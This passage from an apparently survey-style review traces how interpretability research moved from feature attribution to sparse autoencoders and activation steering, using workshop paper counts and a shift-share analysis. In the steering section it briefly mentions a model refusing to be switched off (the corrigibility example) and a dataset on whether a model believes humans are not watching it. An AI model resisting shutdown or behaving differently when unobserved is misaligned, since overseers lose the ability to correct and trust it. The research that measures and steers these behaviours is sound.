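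The top-k autoencoders found features that a person could name. One was active only on adjectives, and another only when an arithmetic expression needed exactly one more part. Menon and colleagues fixed these features at values from strongly negative to strongly positive while the model generated text, but the output did not visibly change. When an expression needed four more parts, the model wrote four at every setting, and the proportion of adjectives in the English sentences stayed the same.

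One explanation is that the features track the input but play no part in the computation, like the unused activation probed in the discussion of BlackboxNLP. Another is that other features carry the same information, so changing one has no effect. Mueller raised the same objection to patching. In either case, a readable label isn't evidence that a feature controls anything. Menon and colleagues added a loss term that favours features with an effect on the output, and in the same artificial languages it often produced features that were both readable and causal.

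*Projecting Assumptions* (2025) also used the English grammar to test several kinds of autoencoder. It found that all but one, SpaDE, had features that tended to be active together across different parts of speech.

### Scoring autoencoders and removing email addresses

BlackboxNLP's two full papers on sparse autoencoders in 2025 were more favourable. The first is about scoring. Researchers often judge features by asking another language model to describe them, which is expensive and gives different answers on different runs. Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, replaced this judge with 5,000 pairs of contrasting stories about 1,000 subjects. The score for an autoencoder is

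*C* + *I* − 0.25*S*.

*C* is the largest difference in any feature's average strength between the two stories of a pair. *I* is the largest difference between any feature's strength on the pair and its average over all pairs. *S* measures sparsity.

Gulko and colleagues compared their scores with those of SAEBench, an existing benchmark that does use a language model as judge. The two benchmarks agreed on which autoencoder was better for 77.3% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. This probably overstates the agreement a little, since they chose the weight of 0.25 to maximise it. Without the sparsity term, agreement was 70.1%. Top-k autoencoders and those trained with *p*-annealing scored highest, and wider autoencoders did better than narrow ones, as in the board games. But *C* and *I* each depend on a single feature, so an autoencoder could score well because of one very responsive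 feature even if its other features make no sense.

*PrivacyScalpel* applies sparse autoencoders to a practical problem, keeping a language model from revealing people's addresses. Frikha and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B further on the Enron emails, a public archive from the bankrupt energy company, and asked it for addresses with 13,200 prompts. The model gave the right address 5.15% of the time. They then tried several ways to suppress the leaks by changing one layer's activations, each with and without a top-k autoencoder of 65,536 features. The accuracy figures are averages over three question-answering tests.

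| Defence | With autoencoder: accuracy | Leaks | Without: accuracy | Leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.52% | 5.15% | 58.77% | 5.15% |
| Switch off 1,000 features or units | 58.25% | 0.03% | 58.07% | 2.83% |
| Switch off 2,000 features or units | 58.05% | 0.01% | 55.40% | 0.01% |
| Steer with a probe on selected features or units | 58.19% | 0.00% | 58.07% | 0.03% |
| Steer with the difference in means | 56.60% | 0.00% | 57.25% | 0.00% |

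These features clearly affect what the model writes, unlike those in the artificial languages. The autoencoder's advantage is less clear. It was largest when the researchers switched off 2,000 features or units, but that comparison is uneven because 2,000 is about 3% of the autoencoder's features and most of the 2,304 units in Gemma's layer. With probe steering, the difference in leaks was about four prompts out of 13,200. With the difference in means, both versions stopped every leak, and the one without an autoencoder kept more accuracy. Frikha and colleagues conclude that sparse features consistently give a better trade-off between privacy and accuracy, but this table does not show a consistent advantage.

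### Two comparisons with simpler methods

The organisers of the ICML 2024 workshop had asked for fair comparisons between mechanistic methods and simple ones. Two teams that together included three of those organisers published such comparisons in early 2025, and the simple methods outperformed sparse autoencoders in both.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether methods could detect a concept in a text and make a model write about it. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. In the steering test, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction while bringing in the concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another language model gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5,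 but a zero on any of them gives 0. This lowers the score for a common failure of steering, where the model mentions the concept constantly and ignores the instruction.

Asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning (further training). For detection, one of the best methods was also one of the simplest. It subtracts the average activations of texts without the concept from those of texts with it, and uses the result as a direction. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task, even though the concepts came from the labels of the autoencoders' own features. The supervised methods needed only 144 examples per concept, which a language model can write for a few cents at most.

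Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied probing in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no questions such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page. They expected autoencoders to help most when data were scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled, or when the test examples differed from the training examples, because a probe that can use only a few meaningful features has less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the data.

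To avoid picking winners after the fact, they imitated someone with a set of tools:

1. Train five kinds of ordinary probe on the activations.
2. Also train a probe on the autoencoder features that differ most between the "yes" and "no" examples, using 16 or 128 of them.
3. For each question, choose the probe that does best on validation data, once with the autoencoder probe among the candidates and once without it.
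4. Compare the two choices on test data that played no part in the selection.

With plenty of clean data, the autoencoder probe was selected for 14 of the 113 questions, and including it as an option made test results slightly worse on average. Results were similar when data were scarce or unbalanced. Validation data are a poor guide when labels are wrong or test examples have changed, so for those cases the researchers compared an autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression, the simplest kind of probe. The autoencoder probe had no advantage with wrong labels and often did worse on changed examples.

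Autoencoder features have labels, which can help reveal faults in a dataset, such as wrong answers or misleading cues. Kantamneni and colleagues found such faults this way, but ordinary probes could expose the same ones. Autoencoder features also did poorly in part of the MIB benchmark later that year.

### Replies to the criticism

Both comparisons give the simple methods labelled examples of an already chosen concept. An autoencoder needs neither the labels nor the choice of concept, and its best use may be to suggest concepts that nobody thought to look for, like the rook threatening a queen. This reply is reasonable but hard to test, and accepting it means giving up the claim that autoencoders are better at detecting or controlling a known concept. Kantamneni and colleagues say their results don't rule out other uses. They cite three earlier successes, including one in which switching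 off features worked better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing a certain kind of code when labelled data were scarce. They also cite two failures, including an attempt to remove knowledge about biological weapons.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that *AxBench* attributed a problem to the autoencoders that was caused by bad labels. Language models had written the labels for the features, and steering with a mislabeled feature produces the wrong concept. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to the tags that users put on posts at Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For example, they matched a feature to the tag "baseball" if it was active in most posts with that tag and few others. They kept only features that also scored well on a measure of influence over the output, and took the 50 best matches. They then tuned the steering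 strength for each feature separately, whereas *AxBench* had used one setting for all.

Autoencoders then came close to *AxBench*'s result for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, but prompting was still better. Jørgensen and Hansen object that prompting has an unfair advantage because the model was trained to follow instructions. That is true, but someone who wants a model to write about a topic such as baseball will still prefer a prompt because it works better.

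The result shows that bad labels and settings explain much of the earlier failure. It is weaker evidence that autoencoders match fine-tuning, because the new test covered only the concepts with the best-matching features, while *AxBench* tested concepts whether or not a good feature existed for them. The new procedure also needs thousands of labelled posts, so it loses the main advantage autoencoders have over probes.

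### The method in 2026

Sparse autoencoders remain a standard part of the field. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives them a long chapter, much of it about known defects. Besides having dead features, an autoencoder can learn the same feature several times or split one concept among several features. Two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points can also learn different features, so it is difficult to claim that either has found the network's own features.

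Some of the work has moved to related methods such as transcoders. A transcoder also uses a sparse dictionary, but it predicts the output of a layer's feed-forward part from its input instead of reconstructing one set of activations, so its features describe a step of the computation. In an example from Sawant and Krejčí, features for "Michael Jordan" and "sport" combine in a later layer to form a feature for a discussion of basketball. Transcoders had reached workshops by 2025, when an extended abstract on BlackboxNLP's list presented WeightLens, which interprets some transcoder features from the weights alone. WeightLens did about as well as, or better than, methods that study when a feature is active.

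It is unclear whether the method's share of workshop papers has risen or fallen since 2024. The three MINT posters make up 9% of that workshop's list, and the two BlackboxNLP papers from 2025 make up 7% of that workshop's full papers. At workshops of this size, the difference is less than one paper. A future decline would also be hard to interpret, because researchers who switch to transcoders are still looking for sparse features.

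## What the NeurIPS and CVPR workshops of 2024 and 2025 accepted

By 2025 researchers were using sparse autoencoders and interventions on image networks as well as language models. That June, CVPR, the main computer-vision conference, hosted a workshop on mechanistic interpretability for vision. Of its 25 papers, 21 mainly study image networks, and none relies mainly on feature attribution. Researchers working on readable models for tabular data still had a workshop in December 2024, when NeurIPS hosted Interpretable AI alongside MINT.

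### What the papers studied

| Label | MINT 2024 (33 posters) | Interpretable AI 2024 (5 of at least 31) | CVPR 2025 (25 papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: classical or tabular | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Model: image network | 3 | 2 | 21 |
| Model: recurrent or other pre-transformer text network | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model: transformer language model | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Model: other or none | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Method: interpretable by design | 0 | 2 | 0 |
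| Method: feature attribution | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Method: concept-based | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Method: probing | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Method: intervention on internals | 14 | 0 | 5 |
| Method: sparse autoencoder | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Method: user study, position paper or other | 11 | 2 | 11 |

The MINT labels are based on the poster titles in the programme on NeurIPS's site. That programme is probably incomplete, because *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) cites another MINT paper, *Steering Clear*, which is not among the 33. Eleven of the 14 intervention papers concern language models. Of the other three, one is about filtering the attention maps of an image generator, and another is about manipulating concepts in time-series forecasting models. The count of 14 may be too low, since a title such as *Pay Attention to What Matters* doesn't indicate the method. MINT had explicitly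 called for papers on interventions, so the large number of them is unsurprising.

The Interpretable AI column is much weaker evidence, because NeurIPS's *Interpretable AI* lists 30 teams of authors but no paper titles. The table covers only five papers, whose titles appear in other records. The team for one of these, on explaining image classifications by showing similar examples, isn't on NeurIPS's list, although Nguyen (2024) announced the paper's acceptance in *IAI Workshop @ NeurIPS 2024 paper accepted*. Several of the papers missing from the table probably study language models, so the zeros in this column mean very little. The two tabular papers, however, show that the workshop still accepted work on tabular data.

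Most of the CVPR labels are also based on the papers' titles. The four papers with the model type "other" study systems that take both images and text as input and answer in text, so they fit neither the image nor the language category.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at NeurIPS 2025 has no column because neither its newsletter, Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Updates, nor ICML's page for the 2026 successor names any accepted papers. According to the newsletter, the organisers wanted work that advances the use of a network's internal states to understand it. Probing, patching and sparse autoencoders fit that description. LIME and short rule lists fall outside it, because LIME doesn't use the model's internal states and a short rule list has no hidden states.

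### Trees and additive models in 2024

According to the NeurIPS programme, the Interpretable AI workshop is the successor to XAI in Action and has the same core team. Its speakers covered both old and new methods. Cynthia Rudin and Rich Caruana spoke on simple models, and Neel Nanda on the evidence about sparse autoencoders. Nanda was also on the panel at MINT the same day.

Caruana's abstract, *The Unexpected Success of GlassBox Learning with Tabular Data* (2024), makes the same case for readable models of tabular data as Rudin's 2018 paper. It adds that these models are easier to correct, make bias easier to detect, and are more likely to protect privacy.

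Caruana also co-wrote one of the tabular papers. A generalised additive model, or GAM, predicts from a sum of separate curves,

score = *β* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … ,

with one curve for each column of the table. Suppose *β* is −1, an age of 70 adds 0.9 and a blood pressure of 150 adds 0.4. The score is 0.3, which corresponds to a risk of about 57% if the model uses the usual logistic formula. A reader can plot each curve and see the whole model. The price is that a plain additive model can't express a joint effect, like the one between "not" and "bad".

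Programs normally fit the curves by adjusting them repeatedly to reduce the error. *GAMformer* (Mueller, Siems and colleagues, 2024) instead uses in-context learning, the ability of a trained network to pick up a task from examples in its input without changing its weights. The network takes the training table as input and returns all the curves in a single pass. Mueller and colleagues trained it only on artificial tables, but it did about as well as other leading GAMs on real classification benchmarks.

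The paper counts as tabular and interpretable by design, since its predictions come from curves the user can read. But a large network that nobody can read now fits those curves, so a user who removes an odd bump at age 60 can't easily find out why the network put it there.

The other tabular paper, *Bivariate Decision Trees* by Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpinan, allows each split in a decision tree to use two features. Suppose borrowers repay whenever their income exceeds their debts. An ordinary tree, which uses one feature per split, needs many splits to approximate that rule, while a bivariate tree can compare income with debts in a single split. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpinan stop at two features because splits that mix many are hard to read. They report that their trees are usually more accurate than ordinary ones and much smaller. Each split is a little harder to understand but can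 still be drawn as a two-dimensional plot. They offer a fast learning algorithm based on CART, the standard tree method, and a slower one that finds better trees.

How small can a readable stand-in for a complicated model be? Bressan and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, study this for combinations of simple rules, such as small trees. They prove that only three cases are possible:

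- The simple rules can't approximate the target to arbitrary accuracy.
- They can, but no general limit exists on how large the combination must be.
- One fixed size is enough for every distribution of the data and every level of accuracy.

There are no cases in between. Even a weak guarantee about size, given in advance, implies the third case. The theorem gives a surprisingly simple answer to a question that the rule-list papers of 2016 could only approach one dataset at a time. But it doesn't give the fixed size, and a tree with a million questions would satisfy it while being too large to be useful.

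The two image papers among the five use explanations people can look at. Nguyen's uses nearest neighbours, which are similar pictures from the likely classes. *Exploiting Interpretable Capabilities with Concept-Enhanced Diffusion and Prototype Networks*, by Carballo Castro, Laguna and colleagues, adds concept labels to existing image models to get more use out of labels that are expensive to collect.

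Some of the accepted papers were not new work. In the call *NeurIPS'24 Workshop*, Yadav (2024) invited already published papers to a separate track with no further peer review, and a journal had already accepted Nguyen's paper. A list of accepted papers is therefore a poor guide to what researchers had just started doing.

Suraj Srinivas helped organise this workshop and XAI in Action. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* (2026), Srinivas recalls that papers proposing new methods far outnumbered those on applications or on the limits of existing methods, even in 2023, when the organisers had asked for applications. The favourite exception was a paper on improving the manufacture of solar cells. Srinivas and colleagues later used a language model to sort interpretability papers at three large conferences and found the same imbalance. If that is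 right, researchers still preferred inventing new methods as they moved from saliency maps to sparse autoencoders.

### How activation steering works

At MINT the commonest intervention was activation steering, which adds steering vectors like the one for corrigibility that Mayne and colleagues tried to decompose. Six of the 33 titles contain the word "steering". The usual recipe, contrastive activation addition, starts from pairs of prompts that differ only in the behaviour of interest:

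1. Write questions with two possible answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. For corrigibility, the first answer might accept being switched off and the second refuse.
2. Run the model on each question twice, once with each answer, and record the activations at one layer and at the token that gives the answer.
3. Subtract the second set of activations from the first for each question, and average the differences. The average is the steering vector *v*.
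4. While the model answers new questions, replace the activations *h* at that layer with *h* + *αv*. The number *α* sets the strength, and a negative value should suppress the behaviour.

Here are three invented pairs for a layer with two units.

| Pair | With the behaviour | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
| 2 | (2, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 2) |
| 3 | (4, 1) | (1, 2) | (3, −1) |

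The average difference is (2, 0). The first unit is higher with the behaviour in all three pairs. The second is higher in one pair and lower in two, and these differences cancel, so they probably reflect the wording of the answers. With *α* = 0.5, the activations (1, 1) become (2, 1).

Steering needs no further training, and the user can turn it up, down or off for each answer. A steering vector is an average that is supposed to work on any input, whereas a patch comes from one particular run.

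That last assumption is a strong one, since the same vector goes onto every activation, including those that already express the behaviour. Two MINT posters propose replacements. One, by Krasheninnikov and Krueger, uses a low-rank change, which alters activations along a few directions and can depend on the input. In the other, *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, Postmus and Abreu (2024) multiply the activations by a matrix computed from examples of the behaviour. If *R* is the average of *hh*ᵀ over the examples, the matrix is

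*C* = *R*(*R* + *a*⁻²*I*)⁻¹,

where *I* is the identity matrix and *a* is a setting. Along a direction where the examples' average squared activation is 9, and with *a* = 1, the matrix multiplies by 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. Where the average is 0.25, it multiplies by 0.2. The model therefore keeps the directions that are active in the examples and loses most of the others. Postmus and Abreu found that this worked better than adding vectors on several tasks.

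### How reliably it works

Steering can easily produce a few striking outputs, so the important tests cover many inputs. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) appeared first at the ICML 2024 workshop and then at the main NeurIPS conference the same year. It tested steering in two chat models of different sizes on many multiple-choice datasets, each for one behaviour.

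For each question, the researchers measured the logit difference between the answer that shows the behaviour and the one that doesn't, at several steering strengths *α*. If steering works, this difference should rise steadily with *α*, so they fitted a straight line to it and used the slope as the measure of "steerability". These are invented results for three questions.

| Question | LD at *α* = −1 | LD at *α* = 0 | LD at *α* = 1 | Slope |
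|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

The vector does the opposite of what it should on the third question. Someone who reported only the average slope, which is 1, would conclude that the vector works.

The real results had the same pattern. Steerability varied widely between questions about the same behaviour, and for some behaviours the vector shifted the model's answers in the wrong direction on nearly half of the questions. Part of the variation came from biases unrelated to the behaviour, such as which letter marked the answer. A vector built from the activations at a token "A" or "B" can easily include information about the letters.

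The researchers also checked whether a vector still worked after the prompt changed. For a dataset that tests whether a model believes that humans are not watching it, they added instructions that encouraged or discouraged this belief. They put these either in the system message, which sets a chat model's general behaviour, or at the start of the question. Vectors often still worked with the changed prompts, but for several behaviours they did not.

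These results held for both models, so they are probably not due to a peculiarity of one. The paper lists the multiple-choice format among its limitations. This matters because people mostly want to steer free text, and a change in the preference for "A" over "B" may not carry over to a whole paragraph, in either direction.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* looked for a way to predict the failures and found that steering works better when the differences in step 3 point in similar directions. In the two-unit example, the difference for pair 2 makes an angle of about 63 degrees with the steering vector, compared with 27 and 18 degrees for the other two pairs. If most pairs were like pair 2, no single direction would represent the behaviour and the average would suit few inputs. Checking the directions takes little computation and can warn users before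 they steer anything, though it doesn't repair a bad vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) continued the work on such predictors.

The choice of test can also make a method look better than it is. *A Timeline and Analysis for Representation Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2024) steered a model towards honesty and scored it on 100 trivia questions by how closely its answers resembled the expected ones. Replies such as "I don't know" got full marks, because admitting ignorance is honest. A steering vector that made the model answer "I don't know" to every question would therefore get a perfect score.

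In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, one of MINT's five spotlight talks, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) argued that most evidence for steering consisted of subjective demonstrations. They asked for tests that resemble the intended use, take account of the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs, allow comparison between behaviours and include baselines. When they applied such a test to two steering methods, some interventions were less effective than earlier papers had reported. Together with the multiple-choice results, this is good evidence that steering shifts behaviour on average but should not be relied on for any single answer.

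### Image networks at CVPR 2025

The organisers of the vision workshop wanted shared tools for image and text models. In their Manifund proposal, *the first workshop on mechanistic interpretability for vision*, they invited work on visualising neurons and attention heads, scaling up methods, benchmarks, and model editing. The papers they accepted included one on Prisma, a software toolkit for vision models.

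CVPR is a vision conference, so the 21 image papers don't show that image networks regained ground in interpretability as a whole. Image networks and feature attribution rose together at WHI 2018 and could have looked like a single trend. In 2025, image networks were common again, but feature attribution was not.

Of the 11 papers from CVPR's 2025 workshop *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* in the conference proceedings, three still study convolutional networks, the kind of model Grad-CAM was designed for. Others study vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token, and diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps.

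Sparse autoencoders transfer easily from language models to vision models because the method works the same way whether the activations come from text or images. Olson, Musashi Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained them on several layers of DINOv2, a vision transformer from Meta, and compared the features with ImageNet's category tree, in which a spaniel is a dog and a dog is an animal. The features partly reproduced this hierarchy, and information about the categories increased from layer to layer in the vector that summarises the whole image.

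Activation patching is harder to transfer to images, because swapping one object in a photograph without disturbing anything else is much harder than changing "John" to "Mary" in a sentence. Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi (2025) avoided this problem by using artificial scenes of three-dimensional objects. They found that models that read both images and text attach a matching marker to an object's image tokens and to the words that describe it, which lets the models connect the two. Image pairs that differ in only one object are hard to make, which may be one reason autoencoder papers outnumbered intervention papers at CVPR, while the reverse was true at MINT.

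A paper by André Longon gives a full explanation of one small computation. People recognise a dog whether it fills the picture or stands far away, and Longon (2025) asked how ResNet18, a convolutional network of a design from 2015, manages the same. The network consists of blocks, and each block adds its own result to what it received:

output = ReLU(input + *F*(input)),

where *F* stands for the block's convolutions. The sum is taken channel by channel. Longon found many channels in which the input responds to a pattern at a small size and *F* responds to the same pattern at a larger size. Here is an invented example for one channel.

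| Image | Input | *F*(input) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pattern | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Large pattern | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| No pattern | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the sum of the two parts recognises the pattern at both sizes. Longon then disabled parts of the network to test whether these channels help it recognise objects at different sizes, and calls the findings tentative. The account of how the channels work is therefore better supported than the claim that the network depends on them.

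## How large the shift was and where it happened

Of the 139 papers in the 2016–2018 workshop lists, 30 mainly built models that people can read directly, 26 mainly scored input features, and none relied mainly on interventions or sparse autoencoders. Of the 86 papers in the 2024 and 2025 lists, 37 relied mainly on interventions or sparse autoencoders, and 2 relied mainly on one of the older methods. Some of this change happened within one continuing workshop, but much of it comes from comparing different workshops.

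### The combined counts

| Label | WHI 2016 | NIPS 2016 | WHI 2017 | NIPS 2017 | WHI 2018 | BlackboxNLP 2018 | BlackboxNLP 2021 | MINT 2024 | BlackboxNLP 2025 | CVPR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers counted | 24 | 31 | 9 | 25 | 17 | 33 | 42 | 33 | 28 | 25 |
| Model: classical or tabular | 15 | 13 | 4 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model: image network | 1 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 21 |
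| Model: pre-transformer text network | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model: transformer language model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 32 | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| Model: other or none | 7 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Method: interpretable by design | 9 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Method: feature attribution | 3 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Method: concept-based | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
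| Method: probing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Method: intervention on internals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 6 | 5 |
| Method: sparse autoencoder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Method: user study, position paper or other | 12 | 14 | 4 | 15 | 8 | 25 | 28 | 11 | 14 | 11 |

The table leaves out XAI in Action, the Interpretable AI workshop and the ICML 2024 workshop, because most of their papers are unclassified.

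Leaving out the Interpretable AI workshop probably exaggerates the shift. The workshop accepted at least 31 papers, and two of the five classified ones are about readable models. If the other 26 were all about readable models or feature attribution, these two methods would account for 30 of 117 papers in 2024 and 2025, or about a quarter, compared with two-fifths in 2016 to 2018. That would still be a decline, but a much smaller one than the table shows. Including the 93 papers from the ICML 2024 workshop would make the shift larger, since its call was for work on the internals of networks.

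### Change inside a workshop and change of workshops

A shift-share calculation, a technique from regional economics, separates the two kinds of change. Let *p*ₛ be the share of papers in workshop series *s* that have some label, and let *w*ₛ be the weight of the series, meaning its share of all the papers counted that year. The change in the overall share *P* is then

Δ*P* = Σₛ (*w̄*ₛ Δ*p*ₛ + *p̄*ₛ Δ*w*ₛ),

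where Δ is the change between two years and a bar marks the average of the two. The first term measures change within a series. The second measures the effect of a series growing or shrinking relative to the others.

In 2018, BlackboxNLP had 33 full papers and WHI had 17. In 2025, BlackboxNLP had 28 and the CVPR workshop had 25. Because WHI and the CVPR workshop each appear in only one of the two years, the calculation holds their shares constant and counts their whole contribution in the second term.

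For interventions and sparse autoencoders together, it runs as follows:

1. BlackboxNLP's weight fell from 33/50 = 0.660 to 28/53 = 0.528, with an average of 0.594.
2. The share of these methods at BlackboxNLP rose from 0 to 8/28 = 0.286. Change within the series therefore contributes 0.594 · 0.286 = 0.170, or 17.0 percentage points.
3. BlackboxNLP's lower weight takes away 0.143 · 0.132 = 0.019, or 1.9 points.
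4. WHI contributes nothing, because it had no such papers. The CVPR workshop had 12 among its 25 and adds 12/53 = 0.226, or 22.6 points.

The sum is 37.7 percentage points, which matches the rise from 0 of 50 papers to 20 of 53. The results for three groups of papers follow, in rounded percentage points.

| Papers | Total change | Within BlackboxNLP | BlackboxNLP's weight | WHI drops out | CVPR comes in |
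|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer language models | +48.9 | +55.5 | −6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Interventions and sparse autoencoders | +37.7 | +17.0 | −1.9 | 0 | +22.6 |
| Readable models and feature attribution | −22.2 | −4.8 | −1.5 | −16.0 | 0 |

The move to transformers took place entirely within BlackboxNLP, as did slightly less than half of the rise in interventions and sparse autoencoders. Most of the decline in readable models and feature attribution came from WHI's absence from the 2025 lists. These methods had never been common at BlackboxNLP, so they could not decline much there.

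The label for *Under the Hood*, the 2018 paper that used probes to correct a language model, is doubtful, but counting it as an intervention would only lower the contribution from within BlackboxNLP from 17.0 to 15.2 points. The choice of workshops changes the result much more. Comparing all six lists from 2016 to 2018, pooled, with the three from 2024 and 2025 brings in both NIPS meetings and MINT, which was new. BlackboxNLP then accounts for about two-fifths of the rise in transformers, a fifth of the rise in the newer methods and less than a tenth of the decline in the older ones. Adding the large ICML 2024 workshop would reduce its share further.

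The older general workshops also changed while they lasted, with image networks becoming more common at both WHI and the NIPS meetings of 2016 and 2017. The two NIPS meetings can count as a series because Andrew Gordon Wilson and William Herlands helped organise both, according to Nuit Blanche and the symposium's proceedings, *Interpretable Machine Learning*. But no paper at WHI or the NIPS meetings used an intervention as its main method, so none of the general workshops counted moved from saliency maps to experiments on internals.

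Conference organisers also influence which series continue. At ICML (2026), they decided case by case whether to accept another edition of an existing workshop or let a new group run one on the same topic. The end of a series is therefore weak evidence that interest in its subject has faded.

### The shift in language research as a whole

Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, studied a much larger set of papers. They retrieved 14,676 from Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, by searching for phrases such as "NLP interpretability" (NLP is natural language processing). They then used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to read the titles and abstracts, keep the 2,009 papers about interpreting systems for text, and label each one's method. One of the two researchers checked 100 papers by hand and found that more than 90% of the labels were correct.

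Within language research, feature attribution fell from about 45% of the papers in 2017 to about 30% in 2024. Explanations that a model writes for its own outputs, which fall under "other" in the workshop counts, rose from about 10% to about 25%. Probing and mechanistic interpretability each made up about 12% of the papers over the decade. This shift from attribution to written explanations differs from the one at the workshops.

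Calderon and Reichart also compared papers that used a large language model (LLM) with papers that didn't. Their figures are percentages of the papers from 2023 and 2024.

| Method | Language research, no LLM | Language research, LLM | Other fields, no LLM | Other fields, LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 37.4 | 19.4 | 41.9 | 24.3 |
| LIME or SHAP | 6.3 | 3.3 | 17.5 | 4.3 |
| Probing | 11.4 | 10.6 | 6.9 | 3.5 |
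| Mechanistic interpretability | 10.6 | 15.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| The model's own explanation | 10.9 | 30.8 | 6.2 | 48.7 |

Researchers in medicine, social science and other fields also moved to large language models, but hardly any studied the models' internal workings. Nearly half of their papers on these models used explanations written by the model itself. Calderon and Reichart warn that the faithfulness of these explanations is still in dispute. The turn to internals therefore happened mostly among people who research language models rather than those who apply them.

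### Mechanistic papers at the main conferences

In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) counted topics in 80,814 main-track papers from five conferences: ACL (the main language conference), CVPR, and the general machine-learning conferences ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR. A program extracted key phrases from titles and authors' keywords, and the researchers merged variants such as "LLM" and "large language model". The last column of the table is calculated from their counts.

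| Year | Mechanistic interpretability | All papers | Per 1,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13 | 12,121 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 27 | 14,399 | 1.9 |
| 2025 | 100 | 19,800 | 5.1 |

The number of papers on the topic grew 3.7 times between 2024 and 2025. The conferences also grew, so the topic's share of all papers grew only 2.7 times, to about half a percent.

The true number is probably well above 100, because counts of this kind depend heavily on wording. In the same data, 3,720 papers from 2025 have a key phrase containing "language model", but only about 1,296 have the label "large language models". Similarly, eight of the BlackboxNLP papers from 2025 mainly use interventions or sparse autoencoders, but only three of the 28 abstracts contain the word "mechanistic", so a search for that word would miss at least five of the eight.

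Khanbayov and Kurban expect the topic to reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027, based on a rule that flags new topics growing fast at several conferences. When they tested the rule on topics from 2022, only 19 of the 71 it flagged (27%) went on to triple, compared with 13.5% of all the topics they followed. The rule also missed interpretability as a whole, which grew 4.4 times but was too old to count as a new topic. The forecast is possible, but the rule's record gives it little support.

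### Why these studies show a smaller or later shift

A workshop on mechanistic interpretability rejects most other work, so nearly all its papers are about model internals, regardless of trends in the rest of the field. Calderon and Reichart count everyone who interprets language systems, and Khanbayov and Kurban count everyone at five large conferences, including people who do no interpretability research. The 0.5% figure is therefore not directly comparable with the 37 of 86 workshop papers.

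The dates differ too. Calderon and Reichart's years run from June to June, so their 2024 data stop before the first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop met that July. Main-conference papers also tend to come after workshop papers. ICML's 2024 workshop accepted 93 papers, but the main tracks of all five conferences together did not reach a similar number of papers with the mechanistic label until 2025. A delay of about a year would produce this pattern, but so would new researchers entering the field in 2025. Distinguishing between these explanations would require tracing individual papers from the workshop to the main conferences.

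Databases miss much of the early work. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched Web of Science, an index of academic publications, for "mechanistic interpretability" and found 23 publications from 2024, about a quarter of the number the ICML workshop alone accepted that year. They note that many relevant papers don't use the term and that others appeared only on blogs and forums. Searches for the term also return papers about mechanisms in biology or medicine that have nothing to do with neural networks, a problem that was worst in the medical database PubMed.

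The same index has 1,963 publications from 2024 under "explainable artificial intelligence", up from 1,274 in 2023. That increase of 689 is 30 times the number of mechanistic publications found for 2024. "Explainable artificial intelligence" covers many methods, so these counts don't measure how many of the papers used saliency maps or SHAP. But the broader research area was still growing quickly while workshop papers turned to model internals.

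### Growth in papers, submissions and attendance

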